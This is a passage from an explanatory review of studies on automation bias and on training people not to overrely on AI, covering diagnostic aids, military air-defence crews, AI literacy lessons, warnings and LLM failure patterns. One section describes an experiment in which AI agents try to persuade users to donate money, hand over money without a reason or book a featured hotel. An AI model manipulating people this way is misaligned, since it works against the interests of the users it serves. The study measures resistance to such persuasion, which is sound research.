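Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it might fail. But they didn't look for faults any more often when no alarm was on. In both experiments, people learned about the particular failure they had experienced but didn't become more careful in general.

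This is partly good news, because people who distrust only the unreliable part of a system can keep using the rest. But training then has to cover every important kind of failure, so its designers need a list of failures. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way of classifying automation errors that would complement an earlier scheme for designing training scenarios. The list is short for an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses, but it would be much longer for a chatbot that drafts, summarises, calculates and cites sources. A user who has caught the chatbot inventing a citation might still trust its arithmetic.

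### How long does one bad experience last?

In a larger experiment at the same laboratory, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) studied what happens after someone experiences a wrong diagnosis. They gave 88 engineering students several hours of practice, admitted only those who passed a skill test, and warned all of them to check the aid's diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final wrong one.

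Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure (20.4%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although it depends on few people.

Seeing the aid fail affected students' behaviour for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly over about 20 correct ones, but they kept checking the aid throughout. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen a failure. Someone who measured only their trust could have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off. The extra checking didn't significantly increase the time they took.

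The researchers found no sign that a longer run of correct advice made people careless. Of the students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The numbers are too small to show that a longer run made people safer, and 20 correct answers is a short run compared with what people see at work.

Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of these five couldn't correctly report what they had just seen. Three, for example, remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student remembered the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

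This is a problem for any lesson that tells people to verify everything. A lawyer can open a case in a legal database, expect it to support the AI's summary, and fail to notice that it doesn't. An employer that counts how many sources its staff open would record this as a successful check.

### Does the 2010 verdict on training go too far?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on pilots and other operators in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

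The verdict is right if "prevented" means eliminated. Even the students who had learned about automation bias followed more than two in five wrong directions, and some people who had experienced a failure were still misled by the next one. But training did reduce errors, though a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that it is pointless. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment, and experiencing a wrong diagnosis reduced them by more than three quarters in Berlin. Manzey also co-wrote the Berlin studies, and the 2010 one concludes that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

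The conclusion that training doesn't reduce automation bias fits instructions better than it fits experience of failures. Instructions to check the automation and a "Verify" prompt made no detectable difference, and most people who had only been told that an alarm could fail missed the first fault it didn't report. A slide saying that AI can make mistakes probably won't do much either.

It is less clear how much an employer could gain by letting staff experience failures, and there is good reason to doubt that the reduction of more than three quarters would hold in ordinary work. In the Berlin experiments, people met the next failure within hours of the first. A plant operator might go months without meeting another, and the phishing research suggests that the effects of a lesson can fade within weeks. Participants in the experiments also knew that researchers were watching how they used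 the aid.

The experiments may also exaggerate how serious automation bias is. Many participants were students with nothing at stake, and none faced the consequences of a failed life-support system. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies of people working with AI and none in four. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine recruited workers from an online platform for tasks in which they had no stake.

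Professionals can also show automation bias. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. When the automated advice was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Physicians and radiologists also sometimes follow wrong advice from AI.

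The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. That seems sensible for people who think a chatbot is always right, but it wouldn't have helped most of Skitka's students, who already expected the aid to fail more often than it did. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If effort is the main obstacle, people may know they ought to check and still not do it.

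### How the US Army and Navy trained their missile crews

Outside the laboratory, people learn how far to trust a machine from rules, drills and colleagues as well as from lessons. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two similar American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire automatically or leave the decision to a person, but the Army and Navy taught their crews to use them in very different ways.

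Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for the Patriot missile system because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said operator training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person had confirmed the decision to fire.

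Training and the Patriot system's earlier success in the 1991 Gulf War had taught its crews to react quickly and trust the machine. More training of that kind would probably have made the problem worse.

The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying aircraft. Several qualified sailors take part, and they can identify an aircraft manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friends from enemies may not be working properly.

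An extreme case of underreliance occurred in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of an attack.

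Kahn and colleagues conclude that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it, particularly under stress. The Vincennes is an imperfect example because the training manual they quote appeared three years after the disaster, so it can't show what that crew had learned. A few accidents also can't show which service's approach is safer, because the two systems face different threats and the comparison doesn't include how often each service's crews corrected the machine or wrongly overruled it.

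Other accidents show what can happen when operators know too little. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing introduced software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Kahn and colleagues report that Boeing had not properly explained the change to pilots. Pilots can hardly watch for failures in a system they don't know about, so they still need basic information about failures, even though the experiments suggest that it isn't enough.

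*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to keep up their manual flying skills and to check continually whether the automation's outputs are reasonable. Manual practice helps pilots check the automation as well as take over from it, because a pilot who seldom flies by hand may not recognise an unreasonable output. The students in Berlin also spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid before they were asked to check its diagnoses. Many people who use AI for unfamiliar work have had no such practice, and telling them to check the output doesn't teach them how.

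## Do general lessons and warnings about AI errors make people accept fewer wrong answers?

Short lessons and general warnings sometimes make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, but not reliably, and few studies show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT made students reject more of its right answers but did not clearly reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. A one-sentence warning cut the share of wrong labels people followed by about two fifths in one experiment and hardly at all in the next.

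General lessons and warnings take much less time than the hours of practice in the Berlin experiments. They might be a page to read, a short class or a notice on the screen before work begins, which is closer to what most schools and employers can provide.

### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of school to read either a control text or a lesson. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its main limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips on using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

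Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose their own answer from four options.

| | Control text | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |
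| c, calculated from these averages | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Only the increase in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Students who got the lesson were more inclined to reject ChatGPT's answers and, if anything, worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

A good explanation of the results is still that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance did fall by 7 points, and the study had too few students to show whether that fall was real.

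Extra suspicion does little for students who can't solve the puzzle, because they usually don't find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong solutions 69 times and then chose the correct answer 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time.

Students who took longer to decide about wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but students who took longer over right solutions also accepted fewer of those. Puppart and Aru take the first result as a sign that overreliance comes from fast thinking. Slow deciders may instead just have been more inclined to reject solutions, perhaps because they were already trying to solve the puzzle themselves.

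The lesson may also have told students little they didn't know. Those who read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Employees who failed phishing tests similarly said the lessons contained little new to them.

### Why 36 students can't show that lessons don't work

The paper's title says that the lesson "does not reduce" overreliance, but the experiment can't show that. Each student saw only four wrong solutions, so one decision moved a student's score by 25 points, and scores varied widely within each group. The lesson's true effect on overreliance could therefore be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The researchers would have needed around 500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 7 points.

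Puppart and Aru acknowledge that their sample was small but suggest that a larger study would be unlikely to find a large effect. However, their data don't rule out a fall of 27 points, which would have nearly halved the control group's rate. The estimate for underreliance is also very imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

They also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. That probably removed some of the least careful people from the lesson group, which should have made the lesson look more effective than it was.

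If the averages are roughly accurate, the lesson did more harm than good. Students lost about two and a half right answers for every wrong one they avoided, even though ChatGPT was wrong on half of the puzzles. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would mean losing nearly 50 right answers for every wrong one avoided.

### Earlier lessons with better results

Two older experiments summarised by Puppart and Aru had more favourable results. In 2021 Chiang and Yin gave people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, and these people overrelied significantly less. The text named a specific weakness, so it was closer to a lesson about one system's weak spots than to a general warning.

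In 2023 Morrill and Noetel tested a five-minute text about AI and found that it reduced both overreliance and underreliance, a sign that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Puppart and Aru don't report how large the improvement was, and they point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already use. The 2021 and 2023 results are best treated as findings about earlier systems and as a reason to run bigger trials with current ones.

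Lessons about AI can also make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment on AI literacy and bad advice, describes a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. This may well have been an improvement, since the AI generally raised people's performance, but an employer can't assume that a lesson on how AI works will make staff more careful.

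### A workshop that taught students what to do next

A lesson might work better if students practise dealing with poor answers as well as hearing that they exist. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

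Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers were likely to be vague or incomplete. The analysis covered 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't.

Workshop students used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They also used slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Their average d′, which measures how well they told complete prompts from incomplete ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28, but that difference wasn't significant either. The workshop may have made students better at telling the prompts apart, or it may have made them more willing to write their own prompts regardless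 of the suggestion.

The students' judgements of the chatbot's answers are more relevant to overreliance than their choice of prompts, because overreliance concerns what people do with the AI's output. Both groups judged answers to complete prompts more favourably than answers to incomplete ones. The gap was larger in the workshop group, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate evaluation. Workshop students also asked a follow-up question after 59% of their incomplete prompts, compared with 28% in the control group. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 in the control group.

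The workshop seems to have taught students to repair a bad exchange, a useful skill that a bare warning can't provide. Control students tended to get worse marks when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop students didn't.

The evidence is fairly weak. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. Students judged only the answers to prompts they had chosen to use, so the two groups were judging different sets of answers.

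Students' questionnaire scores for their views of AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with the quality of their final answers, which supports measuring what people do instead of asking them.

### Warnings before the work begins

A warning takes seconds to read, so even a small benefit could justify it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving users simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, since most people don't know what a benchmark score of 85% means for them. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested something similar, along with a vaguer warning, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*.

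In their three experiments, participants played doctors who had to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI put a label above each picture. The label was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, and those 10 all had the same slight majority of one colour.

In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Those told the error rate followed 13% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for those told the accuracy rate and 29% for those told nothing. The only significant difference was between the first and last of these groups, and it appeared only in the later trials with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate instead of the accuracy rate,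 but those two groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for giving people a figure than for either way of phrasing it.

The second experiment, with 198 people online, tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. People who saw the warning followed about 17% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% among people who didn't see it.

The third experiment repeated the warning with 165 new people. They followed 32% of the wrong labels with it and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another 78 people did the task without the AI and got 4% of the same samples wrong. Across the two experiments that used the general warning, people followed about 24% of the wrong labels with it and 32% without it. So the warning probably helps somewhat, but people who saw it still did far worse than people who had no AI.

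The warning did not noticeably increase errors on correctly labelled samples. In the second experiment, both groups made errors on about 6% of the samples that were just as finely balanced but had a correct label. This suggests that the warning made people better at telling wrong labels from correct ones.

However, anyone who looked at the cells could usually see whether the label was right, just as Skitka's students could check their gauges, so the warning only had to make people look. Checking a chatbot's legal citation takes much more work.

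Vicente and Matute also tested whether people kept making the AI's mistake after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI then misclassified 15% of the critical samples if they had seen the warning and 24% if they hadn't. People who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. The warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so it's uncertain whether the warning protected people from learning the AI's error. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI.

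Warnings can also mislead people. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A stronger message worked no better than a mild one in an experiment at Paderborn University. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort geometric shapes into two types or to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Everyone did the task alone first and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, became steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

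Before the second session, one group heard that the AI was very good, that it might make some errors and that they should use its advice. The other group heard the same, but the instructions also urged them to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The call for scepticism barely changed how often people accepted advice. Those who heard it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. From these averages, d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, was about 1.19 with the call and 1.17 without it. In a more detailed analysis, Peters and Scharlau found that the group that heard the call benefited slightly less from right advice, while any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

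The Paderborn results don't directly contradict those from Deusto, Matute's university. In Paderborn, both groups knew that the AI could make errors, so the experiment tested whether a call for scepticism adds anything to that knowledge. At Deusto, the comparison group heard nothing about errors. The Paderborn tasks were also much harder. Looking again helps people a lot if they can do the task, such as counting cells, but does little for people who can't tell a real face from a fake one. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it.

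The participants in Paderborn noticed when the advice got worse. TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, reports that their trust fell and never fully recovered, even after the AI improved. (The article's abstract describes trust as rising, but its results section matches the centre's account.) Yet they did no better in the final phase than before the errors became frequent. Participants who trusted the AI more gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, which suggests trust mainly affected how readily they followed the AI.

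### Does resisting persuasion count?

One of the most positive recent results concerns persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between answers according to what people are likely to prefer. They gain or lose points, and short explanations cover hallucinations, stereotypes and the ways AI can persuade people. Fan and colleagues wanted to improve on lessons that people only read or watch, and they include a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin in that group.

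Researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to a tutorial called LLMimic or a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The odds of giving in were 42% lower for people who had done the tutorial (p = .045).

Odds 42% lower mean a smaller reduction in the share of people who gave in. If half of the control group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The result is only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 1% to 66%.

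Giving in to persuasion is a different outcome from accepting an error. Someone who declines to donate to Save the Children hasn't caught the AI in a mistake, and the featured hotel may have been a good choice. When a chatbot gives a student a false date, there may be no sales pitch for a trained student to notice.

The tutorial group gave in less often in all three situations, including the charitable one, so people may simply have become warier of requests from an AI. Fan and colleagues see signs that people became more selective. Among those who paid, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the agent that gave no reason ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are a poor measure of how well people told good requests from bad ones.

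Stated trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both the tutorial group and the video group, perhaps because the tutorial and the video both discussed AI's limitations.

### Courses that work like a vaccine

Some teachers want to go further and let students be fooled. They draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. According to the theory, people who meet a weakened form of a misleading argument and learn how to answer it will better resist the full version later.

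*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes an AI course designed along these lines. Students sort tasks by risk, marking a birthday poem green and a contract clause red, for example. For each AI output, they decide whether to accept it, verify it or pass it to a human expert. They also do exercises in which they experience AI failures, such as invented facts and flattering agreement. The exercises start with creative work, where mistakes matter little, and move on to factual and personal questions.

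Komissarov argues that students who have been fooled by a hallucination are more resistant than students who have only heard about hallucinations. That fits the Berlin experiments, but embedded phishing training, which also starts by letting people fail harmlessly, has made little difference.

Komissarov describes the approach as empirically untested for AI. The evidence from the course is informal observations that students first accepted AI output uncritically, then became frustrated by its failures and ended up more selective. The course had no comparison group, and people may go through the same stages just by using AI for several weeks.

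Inoculation against misinformation has helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. This finding comes from a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools for detecting manipulation by chatbots.

Another set of five studies, with 7,286 people, was less encouraging. Inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it didn't help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. *AI Watchdog* adds that it is unclear whether any of this applies to conversations with an AI, where helpful and manipulative replies alternate. Ordinary AI errors may be even harder to spot, because an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, without the emotional language that often helps trained readers recognise a manipulative headline.

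### Intending to ask less, and paying less to use it

People can also avoid AI errors by not asking certain questions. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* tested lessons that encouraged people to think about which health questions they put to ChatGPT. The study randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither, and the analysis included 592 people.

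People rated their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk questions, the kind that usually need a clinician, on a five-point scale. The control group averaged 3.12, compared with 2.69 for people who saw the images and 2.42 for those who saw the animation. Neither lesson changed people's intention to ask lower-risk questions. After either lesson, people knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less.

The selective effect is encouraging, because a lesson that only spread distrust should have lowered both intentions. But the trial measured only intentions, not whether people later asked fewer risky questions or noticed wrong answers to any questions they did ask. The lessons also made it fairly obvious which answer the researchers hoped for.

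Watching an AI fail affects whether people choose to use it afterwards. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

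Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

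People bid less after seeing more errors, but not by much. If the tool kept failing at the rate they had just seen, a chance at the reward was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People may have doubted their own prompts as well as the tool, which would explain why they bid so little after seeing it succeed nine times out of ten.

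Anthis and colleagues found that seeing more errors reduces later use. They didn't test whether seeing errors makes people better at catching them, because participants placed their bids before the tool had produced anything to judge.

### Which studies show better discrimination?

| Result | Studies | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | Vicente and Matute, first two experiments | Checking was very easy, and a third experiment found no clear benefit |
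| | Morrill and Noetel | Simulated AI, and the size of the effect is unclear |
| | Clerc and colleagues, for judging answers | No random assignment, and the groups judged different answers |
| Only a changed threshold | Puppart and Aru | Only 36 students |
| Little change in either | Peters and Scharlau | Both groups knew that the AI could err |
| | Vicente and Matute, third experiment | A modest benefit remains possible |
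| Cannot tell | Chiang and Yin (2021) | A fall in overreliance alone could be mere caution |
| | Fan and colleagues | Measured persuasion |
| | The Australian health trial | Measured intentions |
| | Anthis and colleagues | Measured willingness to pay |
| | Komissarov | No trial |

The clearest gains came when people could check the AI's answer at a glance and only needed a warning to do so. Checking the maths puzzles and the fake photographs took skill, and general advice to be careful didn't teach people how to do it.

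## Can people be taught which questions a particular AI system gets wrong?

People can learn to predict some of a particular AI system's mistakes. In one pair of experiments, teaching participants to do this improved their final answers when the AI was an image recognition system but not when it was a language model. The lessons also go out of date, because companies now replace their models every few months or even weeks.

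If an AI system is much worse at one kind of question than at others, people can be taught when to be careful, which general advice leaves out. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot often gets fractions wrong can use a calculator for those and the chatbot for everything else. A describable type of task on which a given AI system is often wrong is called a failure pattern.

### Finding the mistakes and teaching them

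Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the method into four stages:

1. Researchers give the AI questions with known answers and separate the ones it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.
2. They use software to find what the wrong ones have in common and describe it in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
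3. They turn each description into advice, such as not using the AI for linear equations in one variable, and teach it to users with practice questions.
4. They test whether the users do better.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested an early, pre-ChatGPT version of the method, in which people worked out the patterns for themselves. For each of nine examples, they answered or deferred to the AI, saw the right answer along with two similar examples, and wrote themselves a rule for next time. According to a later summary in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), only half of them described the patterns accurately. That half went on to perform significantly better, though they may have been more attentive to begin with.

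The 2023 version gave people descriptions of the patterns. Software grouped similar images and looked for groups where people relied on the AI when they shouldn't, or didn't when they should. A language model described each group, and the software searched for images that contradicted the description so that the model could revise it. One description changed from a highway at night to a clear and uncongested highway at night.

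Mozannar and colleagues tested this kind of training on crowd workers who had to say whether a blurred photo taken from a car showed a traffic light. The AI was right 78% of the time, and people working alone were right 72% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%. The researchers then tried the training with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from anatomy to marketing. Training had no effect on that task, and showing untrained people advice beside each question made them do worse.

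In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) put a short note beside each item that fitted a failure pattern, instead of training participants. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, sorted satellite images or identified birds. A simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% or 20% of the items that fitted one of two failure patterns.

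People with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but they did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who had the AI without the notes. The notes did help with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI kept confusing. On those birds, people who saw the AI's answer without a note did worse than people with no AI.

In the fake-review task, people who saw a note saying that the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks did no better on those reviews than people who didn't see it. This is odd because every review was either real or fake, so they could have reversed the AI's verdict and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A lesson apparently has to tell people what to do about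 a failure pattern as well as describe it.

### Which patterns are worth teaching?

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern belongs in a lesson:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all the AI's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

A pattern with high coverage accounts for many of the AI's mistakes, and one with a high error ratio picks out questions that the AI tends to get wrong. An error ratio of 0.5 means the AI gives one wrong answer for every two right ones, so it is wrong a third of the time.

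Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. One lesson warns users about questions that take several steps to answer, and another about questions that involve converting times between time zones.

| | Several steps | Time zones |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fit | 600 | 15 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Right answers | 560 | 5 |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Error ratio | 0.07 | 2 |
| Right answers given up for each wrong one avoided | 14 | 0.5 |

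The first lesson covers four fifths of the AI's mistakes but is close to useless, because a user who followed it would stop using the AI for 60% of their questions, and the AI was right on 93% of those. The second lesson covers far fewer mistakes, but a user who followed it would give up almost no correct answers.

The last row of the table is 1 divided by the error ratio. If a user avoids the AI whenever a pattern applies, teaching the pattern helps only if one wrong answer does more harm than losing that many right ones. Stringham and colleagues note that even a pattern with an error ratio of 0.33 may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis.

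A general warning that AI makes mistakes is the extreme case. It covers all the errors, and its error ratio equals the AI's overall error ratio, about 0.05 here.

### Can software find the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues tested whether Mozannar and colleagues failed with GPT-3.5 because language models' mistakes follow no pattern. They used 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills, and counted a skill as a failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

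So the patterns existed, but most of the errors fell outside them. Someone who remembered all five of GPT-3.5's patterns would still have no warning of 62% of its errors. For GPT-4o, the figure would be 89%.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find these patterns without the labels. The simplest of four methods worked best. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the questions that an AI got wrong and asked what they had in common. A second language model scored the descriptions against the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). In its basic form, the simple method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the AI and the questions. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 method never scored above 3.25.

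Stringham and colleagues consider a score of 4 usually good enough for teaching, but descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. One such description was "requires addition of fractions", when the real pattern also included subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. A user taught this description would keep trusting the AI to divide fractions.

Even the simple method's best score is less impressive than it looks, because it came from MMLU's maths questions. GPT-3.5 did so badly on these that all five subjects counted as failure patterns, so a description of almost any maths topic in the set would have matched one. The method also uses only wrong answers, so it can't check whether a feature is as common among right ones. It could easily produce the lesson about questions with several steps. The scores wouldn't show this, because they measure only whether the software found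 the known patterns, not how many false ones it added.

### Twenty people predict GPT-3.5's mistakes

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the 2023 experiment had also used the wrong test. Mozannar and colleagues had measured whether people's final answers were correct, so Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could predict when the AI would be wrong.

The researchers showed 20 people 20 MMLU questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses, using the descriptions the 2023 software produced, and asked about the same questions again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 predicted better. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. People without graduate-level training in computer science gained about 20 percentage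 points, and people with it gained about 11.

This is encouraging, particularly since the descriptions were imperfect. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions a second time. Because it reused the questions, the study also didn't test whether people could apply the lesson to new ones.

The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may have wanted the study to succeed. Stringham and colleagues had first tried crowd workers, but some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six people to have understood them. An employer's staff might be more like the crowd workers than like the doctoral students.

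Predictions also got worse in four subjects. The table shows the largest gain and all four losses.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Each of these figures is based on very few questions, but the losses are large. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. Users have to remember a pattern and also recognise it in an unlabelled question.

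Correct predictions rose from 0% to 63% on the questions that matched none of the patterns in the lesson. People may have sensibly reasoned from the absence of a warning, or the lesson may have changed how readily they would use the AI for anything. Studies of general warnings have the same ambiguity.

### Why better predictions may not mean better answers

Someone can know exactly where an AI is weak and still do no better, because they can't answer those questions either. Suppose an AI gets two thirds of the questions in some pattern right, which is bad enough to meet the 0.5 cut-off, and a user would get only 40% of them right alone. If the user learns the pattern perfectly and stops using the AI for those questions, they accept none of its wrong answers, but their score on those questions drops from 67% to 40%.

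A user could learn to predict accurately which questions the AI gets wrong and still use its answers to them. They would then be as overreliant as before the lesson.

Coverage and error ratio can't detect this problem because they describe only the AI. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 method accounted for it by comparing the AI's performance with people's. That may partly explain why training helped with traffic lights, where people were nearly as accurate as the AI, so a person who knew when to ignore it could make a reasonably accurate judgment alone. But the two experiments differed in so many ways that this is only a guess.

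Outside the laboratory, people can often look something up or ask someone instead of relying on the AI or their own memory. A lawyer who expects an AI to invent citations, for example, can find the right case in a legal database. Predicting the AI's failures is more useful when people have these options, so an experiment that allows neither will underestimate the value of teaching people to predict them.

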